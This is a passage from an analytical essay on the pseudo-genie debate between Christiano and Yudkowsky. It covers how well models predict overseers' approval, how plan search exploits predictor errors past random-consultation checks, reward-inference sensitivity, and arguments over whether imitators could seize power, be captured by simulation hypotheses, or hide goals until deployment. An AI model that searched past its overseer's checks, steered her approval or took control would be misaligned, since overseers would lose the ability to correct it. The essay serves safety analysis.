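Limited evidence is part of the difficulty. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical method on the same background information and up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers never reached 0.29, so the 500 earlier answers seem to contain limited information about how someone will respond to a new question. This supports Yudkowsky's view of the barrels, that a person's earlier answers may not determine the next one. An overseer's record of real decisions might be more informative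 than a personality questionnaire, but no one can assume that it is.

People aren't good at guessing where twins will fail, either. The researchers asked 68 respondents, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the average answers of people and twins in five of the experiments. The real effect on people fell within the uncertainty range of the group's forecast in all five, but the effect on twins fell outside it in three.

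### How averages hide individuals

The twins' reputation depended heavily on which correlation the researchers calculated. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, while Park and colleagues compared one person's answers to different questions, which gave a much higher figure. An invented example shows how both figures can describe the same predictions. Four managers rate three plans from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the model makes the same predictions for every manager.

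| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Real average | Prediction for each manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy new laptops | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Move the office | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut the night shift | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between the real averages and the predictions is 1. Correlating each manager's three ratings with the three predictions instead gives 0.87 for Ana, 0.50 for Ben, and 1 for both Chloe and Dan, an average of 0.84. The predictions are off by 1.17 points on average, which is an accuracy of 0.81 by Peng's measure, higher than that of the real twins.

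Yet the model predicts the same rating from every manager for any single plan, so its predictions can't show who is for the plan and who is against it. Peng and colleagues would count the correlation across people as zero. A system that acts on any rating of 4 or more would move Ana's office despite the strongest objection she can express. The first three figures show no sign of this. An auditor could notice the lack of variety by comparing the spread of predicted ratings with that of real ones, but would need Ana's own answer to learn that the model was wrong about her.

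Correlation across people can also improve while the individual errors stay the same size. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. With more information it predicts 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still off by one point. A pseudo-genie with only one overseer gains little from correctly ranking her as more cautious than her colleagues if it still wrongly predicts whether she would say "yes" or "no".

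### Training models to please

Most chatbots are trained in two stages. In the first, the model learns to continue text that people wrote, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which produces what researchers call an aligned model. Peng and colleagues cite several earlier works, including *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for the point that models lean towards flattery and approved behaviour, which makes them worse at predicting people.

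Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured the effect of the second stage. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and an aligned version from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In some games, players bargained over a sum of money or the price of an object. In others, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's claims, or two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. For every decision, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to "accept" or its equivalent. The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison.

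| Decisions | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The ratio of almost ten to one compares how often base and aligned models won, so it doesn't mean that aligned models made ten times as many errors. Some gaps were still large. Among the biggest models, the base version's correlation with people's bargaining decisions was typically 0.36 higher than the aligned version's. The researchers left out pairs in which both models predicted poorly.

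The last two rows show that the second stage improves some predictions and worsens others. Aligned models were better at predicting people in games played once, where behaviour is closer to what game theory recommends, and in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. From the second round on, base models did better, winning by 82 to 4 in bargaining. By then the players had a history, and people hold grudges, retaliate and bluff. Human raters tend not to reward a model for such behaviour, so the second stage makes the model less likely to predict it.

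A formula that Shapira and colleagues use to explain this shows how it could affect rare objections. In the standard method, the trained model's probability for an answer *x* is proportional to

π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability, *r*(*x*) is the raters' score and β controls how far training may move the model. Suppose the base model gives an angry refusal a probability of 2%, and raters score it 2β lower than a polite approval. Training multiplies the odds of approval by e², or about 7.4, and the probability of refusal falls to about 0.3%. Christiano's classifier, which flags any instruction with a 1% chance of a vigorous objection, would have caught this case before the second stage and would miss it afterwards.

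Asking the model to predict a human instead of answering for itself did not remove the problem. Base models still won 105 comparisons and lost 3 in the bargaining and negotiation games. Training on the overseer's real answers might undo some of the damage, as it did for calibration in the experiment with Luxembourgish news comments. The comparison included only open models, because developers of closed models rarely release the base versions. The human players faced machine opponents, although they did not know this for certain, and they might have played differently against people.

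Working under an overseer is more like a game with many rounds than a single choice. After several disappointments, the overseer may refuse a request that she would have approved on the first day. An aligned model will probably predict more patience than she has, and a reviewer may well accept the prediction because people expect a sensible overseer to be patient.

### Simulated customers who seldom complain

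Companies that build AI agents for customer service often test them on language models that play the customers, which is cheaper than hiring people. The developers then rely on predicted human reactions, much as a pseudo-genie does.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated customers were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded.

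The lack of pushback matters most for the 2015 dispute, because a pseudo-genie will go ahead too often if the overseer it predicts objects too little. Someone who reads a transcript with a polite, helpful customer has no reason to think a real customer would have complained, and the researchers could establish the difference only by recruiting real customers.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks. Tests with simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Such errors can partly cancel out in an overall success rate. The simulations were least like the real users who spoke African American Vernacular English or Indian English. An overseer whose speech or background is rare in the training data may therefore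 get a less accurate predictor than her colleagues do.

### What it took to find the errors

Some of these errors were visible in a single answer, while others required hundreds of volunteers.

| How researchers noticed | Examples | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| At a glance | Recalling 256 digits; responding in a millisecond | The right question, and ordinary knowledge of people |
| By altering the task | Ignoring an order always to answer "J" | A change to which people's reaction is certain |
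| By comparing many answers at once | Runs that never switch machines; aligned models' poor forecasts of later rounds | Records of real behaviour in the same task |
| Only with new human data | Twins that barely differ from a generic model; missing default effect; customers who seldom complain | People willing to answer the same new questions |

Christiano's argument best fits the errors in the first two rows. Once someone had asked the right question, even a non-expert could see that the answers were plainly wrong. A designer can also run such tests in advance without using the overseer's time, for example by adding a rule that forbids a familiar purchase and checking that the forecast changes. But the model made these errors even though they were obvious, so a good predictor can't be relied on to avoid an error just because it is obvious.

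The errors in the other two rows fit Yudkowsky's worries better. Each forecast was plausible, and the good headline figures made closer inspection seem unnecessary. They also fit Christiano's proposal, because the random consultations would collect the kind of matched human answers that exposed these errors. A few hundred consultations would reveal a predictor that can't distinguish the overseer from an average person, provided someone compares its accuracy with that of a model given no information about her.

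These studies don't settle whether a predictor would forecast that a sensible person approves of a catastrophe. Participants played for points, answered surveys or returned imaginary purchases, so they had little reason to object strongly to anything. The strong claim is about orders that would kill people or make them lose control of their machines. A twin that is off by 1.5 points on a question about advertising might still predict with certainty that the person it models wants to live.

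A predictor that made no catastrophic errors on such tests could still make them in use. If it made none in 10,050 decisions, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the same arithmetic that gives the number of consultations for a rare objection. At a million decisions a day, that rate would produce 300 catastrophic errors daily. Binz and colleagues' main comparison covered 992,867 responses, about a hundred times as many, and a predictor that made no catastrophic errors there could still make as many as three a day. Both figures assume that the decisions in use resemble those in the test, so they don't apply to unprecedented situations.

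## Errors that search finds, and imitators that stop behaving like people

The error rate in a test is a good guide to the error rate in use only if the decisions being predicted are similar in both. A system can make them differ, even when nothing in the world has changed, by drawing up many plans and carrying out the one with the highest predicted approval. A plan's predicted approval may be high because the overseer would like it or because the predictor overrates it, and a search for high predictions finds plans of both kinds.

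### Picking the plan with the best forecast

Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts that the overseer would approve one plan in 1,000. A system that draws up a single plan has a 0.1% chance of encountering this error. If it draws up *n* plans and the errors are independent, its chance of encountering at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans compared | Chance of at least one wrongly accepted plan |
|---|---|
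| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The system won't necessarily choose a bad plan that it finds. If the plan's forecast is only average among a hundred acceptable plans, the system will probably choose another. But an error that makes a bad plan look acceptable can easily make it look excellent. If the predictor misses a plan's main drawback, the system compares that plan's forecast with forecasts that include the other plans' drawbacks.

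Search also inflates ordinary errors. Suppose the overseer's real opinions of plans follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and the predictor's errors follow another bell curve of the same size. The plan with the highest predicted score then scores about 2.2 points on average in a search of ten plans, and about 4.6 in a search of 1,000. In both cases half of the score is error, although the average error over all plans is zero. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The larger search is still worthwhile here, because the overseer's real opinion of the plan it finds averages 2.3 points, compared with 1.1 for the smaller search.

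Rare, large errors do far more damage. If the predictor overrates one plan in 1,000 by ten points and is exactly right about the rest, its average error is only 0.01 points. But a search over 1,000 plans will choose an overrated plan 63% of the time, and that plan is worth little more than one picked at random.

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers the extreme case of a search through all possible futures. Unless people's criteria for a good future are perfect, some terrible futures will satisfy them, and an unconstrained search will eventually find these even if nobody designed them as traps. Closer inspection wouldn't help, because these futures would also appeal to the people inspecting them. An earlier proposal of Christiano's inspired the idea.

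Tests on random plans won't show the problem. With the rare, large errors above, the predictor is wrong about 0.1% of random plans but 63% of the plans the system chooses. Christiano's random consultations cover the chosen plans, so each one has a 63% chance of exposing the fault. But at his rate of 0.001% of decisions, the system makes about 158,000 decisions on average before that happens, and about 100,000 of them are wrong.

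### Whether a pseudo-genie searches at all

Christiano replied that his classifier, which flags orders with a 1% chance of a vigorous objection, screens predictions of what a human would order, not plans the system has optimised to get past it. A person who thinks up an order isn't looking for weaknesses in a classifier, so an accurate prediction of her order won't target them either. He granted that a person may choose the most ambitious order that doesn't kill anyone, but claimed that this puts no significant extra burden on the predictor.

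The reply works well when the predictor forecasts the overseer's next order, but less well when it judges plans that the system proposes, because a system that revises its plan after every predicted refusal is searching, even if nobody meant it to. Suppose the predictor wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000 and always accepts good ones. The share of accepted plans that are bad is then about 9% on an easy job, where one plan in 100 is good, and about 91% on a hard job, where only one in 10,000 is.

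A real genie can revise its plans too, but its overseer will become suspicious after refusing twenty versions, and she can answer only so many questions a day. A predictor can answer 10,000 in the time she takes to read one. Access to so many fast answers can break Yudkowsky's condition that the conversion add no new ways to choose outputs for the reaction they will get, even if the designer changes nothing else.

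A designer can limit the damage by limiting the number of attempts. If the system may try only five plans before it has to call the real overseer, the chance that a wrongly accepted plan is among them is about 0.5%. The drawback is that the system will call her more often on hard jobs, though those are also where she is most likely to be useful.

### Approval given by mistake

A perfect predictor would still forecast the overseer's mistakes. Yudkowsky described a design that searches for plans with high predicted approval and finds one that Christiano really would mistakenly approve, although it kills him.

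Suppose one plan in 10,000 would fool the overseer in this way. A search over 10,000 plans will include at least one such plan 63% of the time, however good the predictor is. If the coin lands heads and the system consults her, she approves the plan, and her answer counts as evidence that the predictor is accurate. Comparing forecasts with her answers can't reveal this failure, because the forecasts and answers agree.

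The strong claim has an exception for cases where the real genie would have failed too. But a real genie that shows its overseer ten plans has only about a 0.1% chance of including one that would fool her. The exception therefore covers a pseudo-genie only if the real genie would have searched equally hard.

Predicting careful verdicts, as Christiano wants to do, reduces this risk. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would fool a hurried reader, and an hour's study exposes 99% of those. Only one plan in a million then gets through, and a search over 10,000 plans finds one about 1% of the time. A search over a million plans brings the chance back to 63%, so judgement has to improve as the search grows.

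Yudkowsky thought that a design that did important work, and would kill someone only if it made a prediction error, would in principle solve the whole problem of building a safe AI. He didn't believe Christiano had presented such a design. If Christiano ever described a design precisely enough to analyse, Yudkowsky expected to conclude that it would kill its operator. He also expected that Christiano would disagree and that mathematics alone couldn't settle the disagreement.

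### Answering as a person would answer

Christiano later worried about a related problem in models that answer questions about the world. Developers want such a model to work out what is happening and express it in terms people understand. If they train it on people's answers, it may instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the available evidence and say that.

One of his examples is the question of whether there is a cat in a room. If a camera shows a cat and there really is one, both methods give "yes". If someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a cat that isn't there, an honest model with information about the tampering gives "no", but a model that imitates a person's answer still gives "yes". This reverses the barrel story, because here the machine has information that the person lacks.

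Training examples with reliable evidence can't distinguish the honest method from answering as a person would. Christiano also thought the second might be easier to learn, because the honest method has to translate between the machine's concepts and the human's. He admitted that this argument felt shaky. He was less worried about facts for which people have no concepts, since such facts matter only if they have effects that people do understand.

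He considered several remedies. One was to check whether answers stay consistent when the situation changes slightly. If the camera turned a little to the left, for example, a real cat would still be in the room, but a false picture might show inconsistencies. He couldn't see how to define such changes in the machine's own terms. Another remedy was to have AI helpers gather more evidence, but he expected this to help only modestly unless the extra evidence was impossible to fake.

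A pseudo-genie's predictor is meant to answer as the person would. Suppose the system has information that people are sleeping in a warehouse, and the overseer doesn't. The accurate forecast is that she will approve the warehouse's demolition. It is safer to predict what she would say if she had all the information the system has. Consulting her can test this second forecast only if the system first gives her the relevant facts in a way she can follow.

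### Small errors that ruin an inferred goal

A predictor that has to handle new situations will probably need some representation of the overseer's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. It usually describes goals with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and it requires a model of how people act on their goals.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) asked how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be to infer people's rewards from what they do. They proved that small biases in behaviour can cause enormous errors in the inferred rewards if an adversary chooses the biases. They also found conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model lowers the maximum error in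 the rewards.

A simple case shows how a small error can grow. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, and do so less often the worse it is. With two options, if a person picks the first with probability *p*, the model infers that its reward is higher by

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose an overseer hates losing old records and means to refuse 99.99% of requests to delete them. The formula implies that keeping the records is worth 9.2 more to her than deleting them. But she clicks the wrong button once in a thousand answers, so the system sees her refuse only 99.89% of the time. If its model of her doesn't include slips, it infers a difference of 6.8. Both figures give almost the same forecast of her next click. But with the lower figure, the system would wrongly conclude that she wants a plan that deletes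 the records and gains her something worth 8.

The inferred reward is so sensitive here because her choices are nearly certain. When *p* is 50%, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point changes the inferred reward by only 0.004. As *p* approaches 100%, the inferred reward grows without limit, so even a tiny change in her behaviour can change it greatly.

The guarantee that Hong and colleagues proved assumes strong log-concavity, which rules this out. Roughly, the observed behaviour must become clearly less likely as the assumed rewards move away from the best-fitting ones. More precisely, the logarithm of the likelihood must curve downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. In the example, the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when she picks each option half the time. It falls to about 0.0001 when she refuses 99.99% of the time, so her strongest objections are the hardest to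 measure from her choices.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) called the guarantee's requirement of strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition" and noted that Hong and colleagues had not established whether it normally holds. The guarantee also assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. For instance, adding five points to every option's reward doesn't change what a person chooses, so the original and altered reward functions fit the data equally well.

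Skalse and Abate also objected to measuring error by the ordinary distance between two sets of rewards. If one person values tea at 0.001 and coffee at 0, and another has the figures reversed, the distance between their rewards is tiny although they make opposite choices. If a third person values tea at 1,000 and coffee at 0, the distance from the first person's rewards is huge although both choose tea. Skalse and Abate instead used a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

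They used this measure to work out which errors are harmless in a wide class of models of human behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality. They concluded that even very mild errors can lead to very large mistakes about a person's goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the practical purpose of such work is to find out how much error a designer has to remove before the inferred goals are accurate.

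A pseudo-genie that only forecasts "yes" or "no" in familiar cases largely avoids the problem, since the errors barely affect those forecasts. It is more vulnerable when it has to apply what it has learned to something new. Christiano claims that a mistaken pseudo-genie still aims at what its overseer wants, but this depends on how well the system has inferred what she wants, and a good record of forecasts is weak evidence that it has inferred this well.

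### Whether a good imitator could seize power

An imitator with a badly wrong idea of people might do things no person would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They earlier worked with Nanda on the imitator that asks for help when its models of a person disagree.

They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept its extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Advanced imitators will probably imitate people well, so they probably won't do this.

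This argument is close to Christiano's strong claim, because it treats the catastrophe as a glaring error that a good learner should avoid. It also has the same weakness, which is that training corrects an imitator for errors it makes on examples in its data, and none of those examples gives anyone a real chance to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter can answer that the imitator doesn't need such an example, because it has plenty of evidence that people don't want humanity to die out and can learn this even if it is wrong about many finer points of human values.

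They then reject six arguments for the opposite view, which they took from Yudkowsky, Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

| Origin | How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Part of it chooses what to think about, and seeks power in order to predict better | That part has no reason to think its choices affect the outside world |
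| Christiano, 2016 | It suspects that distant beings produce its data, and copies errors they insert | A simpler explanation fits the same data |
| Krueger, 2019 | "Do this as well as possible" is simpler to learn than "do this as a person would" | People never seize the world to finish a task, and the data show this |
| Branwen, 2022 | It continues its own record as a story about an AI that takes over | The human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the real world |
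| Yudkowsky, 2023 | To simulate human planning it must be able to plan, and control over people is useful for most plans | Simulating a plan doesn't carry it out |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A part with its own goal imitates well during training and pursues the goal later | Training would wear away a part that adds nothing to accuracy |

Not everyone in the table thinks the danger is likely. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct, and that Branwen finds his scenario only plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter are less sure of their last objection than of the others, because it depends on how developers build future networks and is weaker if the same parts of a network do several jobs.

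### A predictor that thinks it may be in a simulation

In the December 2015 exchange, Christiano set aside the possibility that a predictor would believe it was in a simulation and predict bizarre orders, which he and Yudkowsky had already discussed in June. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes the basic problem. Suppose an AI believes that a superintelligence somewhere is running a million copies of it, and it can't tell whether it is one of them. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it will put the chance that it is the original at about one in a million, and will expect its "overseer" to say whatever the superintelligence would have her say.

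The danger comes from what the AI believes, so a distant superintelligence doesn't have to send a message or break into anything. Arbital lists conditions under which the problem would arise by default. The AI must reason about what causes the data it receives and think that distant superintelligences would care about influencing it. Its goals must also depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, as a pseudo-genie's do. Yudkowsky preferred to keep most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano thought it futile to try to stop a sophisticated system from considering an idea that people can think of.

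Christiano (2015) distinguished a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few errors because of its belief, and people correct them. This limits the damage if a few errors can't do much harm. He called this condition very hard to meet, because every predictor could make the same error at once and continue until somebody intervened. In the severe form, the AI is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. He classed this as a failure of learning, because a good learner should conclude after a hundred errors that it isn't in a simulation.

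The arithmetic supports him if the simulation theory predicts something unusual. Suppose the theory gives each order a 50% chance of being bizarre. Each normal order then halves the odds in favour of the theory. A 99.999% probability that the theory is true means odds of about 100,000 to 1, and 17 normal orders in a row would bring those below even. Odds of a trillion trillion to one would take 80 normal orders.

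Yudkowsky asked whether the belief would be an error at all. Simulating an early AI takes very little computation, so a superintelligence would have a reason to run such simulations if only real ones could influence the AI. The belief could then be true, and a method that removes only false beliefs would not remove it. Christiano replied that calling such beliefs true or false takes too much philosophy for granted. He considers giving every copy equal weight to be itself a serious failure of learning. He pointed out that AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent, also includes predictors that contradict the simulation argument, some of them quite simple.

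Normal orders are no evidence against a simulation theory that predicts normal orders until one important moment. Christiano's 2016 argument, as Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, concerns theories of this kind:

1. A good predictor considers many explanations of its data and favours simple ones that fit.
2. One explanation is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data, in case a predictor is trying to explain exactly these observations.
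3. Such beings could gain influence over the predictor's world by adding a few well-timed errors.
4. "Intelligent beings who pursue their interests" is a simple idea, so the predictor should take the explanation seriously.
5. A predictor that takes it seriously may copy the errors.

Cohen and Hutter agree that the explanation is coherent but deny that it is simple. The beings would have to hit on the right data by luck. Christiano answered that the beings would concentrate on worlds that are important and easy to influence. But another explanation could then leave the beings out and have the data come directly from such a world. Both explanations must still specify which world it is and where in it the data come from, so the one with the beings is longer. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were part of the simplest explanation of a machine's data, people ought to believe the same explanation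 about their own lives.

A common mathematical form of Occam's razor halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. If including the beings adds twenty bits, that explanation starts out about a millionth as probable as the simpler one. The ratio stays the same as long as both fit the data equally well. A pseudo-genie that acts on the most probable prediction would be unaffected by the beings' explanation, while one that samples from its predictions would follow the beings' errors about one time in a million.

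The result depends on how many bits the beings add. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument could say that the beings' interests pick out the important worlds without a separate definition of "important", which might make the explanation that includes them the shorter one. Cohen and Hutter reply that intelligence alone doesn't lead anyone to adopt such a resource-intensive scheme, when the payoff is so abstract and nobody can check whether it worked, so the explanation must also include a motive for adopting it. They don't calculate the length of either explanation.

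### A planner inside the predictor

Predicting a long piece of human reasoning can require a lot of reasoning. If a mathematician will spend two weeks on a problem, a predictor of her answer may have to break the problem into parts and decide which ones to work on. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument starts from such decisions. Cohen and Hutter set it out like this:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
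2. Very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. These choices serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to reach with complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the predictor that makes the choices will recognise this and try to take control.

They reject the last two steps. Step 4 is most plausible for long-term goals, but finishing the next prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main objection is to step 5, because the part that chooses would need to believe that its choices can affect the world.

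So far, this part's choices have affected only the calculation. Engineers design computers so that a calculation has no effect on the outside world until it produces a result, and by then this part has finished its work. The belief "my choices affect this calculation" therefore explains all its experience. The belief "my choices affect a computer on Earth, and through it the world" is more complicated and explains nothing more, so Occam's razor should favour the simpler belief.

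Cohen and Hutter argue that the second belief requires extra description even if a predictor of people already needs a detailed model of the Earth, which could include the predictor's own computer. Their reason is that such a model describes only what actually happens, while an agent choosing between two actions also has to know what would happen if it took the other one. Connecting its possible choices to the model takes extra description, and nothing in its experience justifies adding it.

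Their reasoning fits a pseudo-genie less well, because the system acts on the forecasts and later data can show the results. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the overseer will approve a purchase, and the system makes it. If she says "yes" mainly because the purchase has already gone through, the forecast has helped cause the approval it predicted. Training that scored a predictor over several months could reward it for making her easier to predict. Designers can reduce this risk by scoring each forecast separately and asking for her verdict before she learns what the system did.

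Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a machine which can simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous in itself. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account has no effect until something sends the emails. They also distinguish human planning, which is often good but a little lazy, from ruthless planning, which would use every resource within reach, and they argue that only the human kind helps to predict people.

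A pseudo-genie carries out predicted orders, so it matters whether the simulated planner has the right goal. A predictor might be very good at planning but only fair at working out what people want. Its forecasts would look right whenever its guess of the goal was close enough, but in a new situation it might produce a skilful plan for the wrong goal. A very accurate predictor wouldn't make this mistake, and a poor one would be less dangerous because its plans would be bad.

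### Predicting people without thinking like them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a machine which learns from human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone writing "8,633 = 89 × 97" can pick the two prime numbers and multiply them. A model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors, which becomes extremely hard when the numbers are large. An author may also spend hours on a page that the model has to predict one piece at a time, with only a short calculation for each.

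Yudkowsky's most relevant example is human error. A language model learns to predict people's mistakes, which isn't the same as being prone to them. He compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to make that person's mistakes on cue, though she may be much cleverer than the character. Because predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person, he concludes that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking as people do.

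Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted the point about ability but objected to the reasoning. One reviewer argued that the essay shows what developers train the models to do, while its title makes a claim about what the models are. The reviewer also disputed the comparison with "being an actual human", because more intelligent humans are better at human tasks, so human ability isn't the limit for those tasks either. Defenders replied that the essay needs only the claim that training to predict text keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches the human level.

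Cohen and Hutter's argument is about what an imitator does and allows it to be cleverer than the people it imitates, so the essay doesn't refute that argument. As long as the imitation is accurate, observers see ordinary human behaviour. The imitation may fail in situations unlike those the imitator learned from. A person in a new situation tends to make human mistakes, but an imitator that thinks differently may make very different ones. It may also receive inputs that no person ever gets, such as convincing evidence that it is a program. Human reviewers should find such mistakes strange, but that helps only if somebody sees them in time.

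Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that learn only to imitate. They see a serious threat in agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible, and want regulators to treat these agents separately from imitators. Few current language models fit neatly into the safer group. A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's essay remarked that its question had become academic by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and training on human ratings. A pseudo-genie doesn't fit neatly either, because even if its predictor is a pure imitator, the genie around it still searches for plans, and Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't show that this search is safe.
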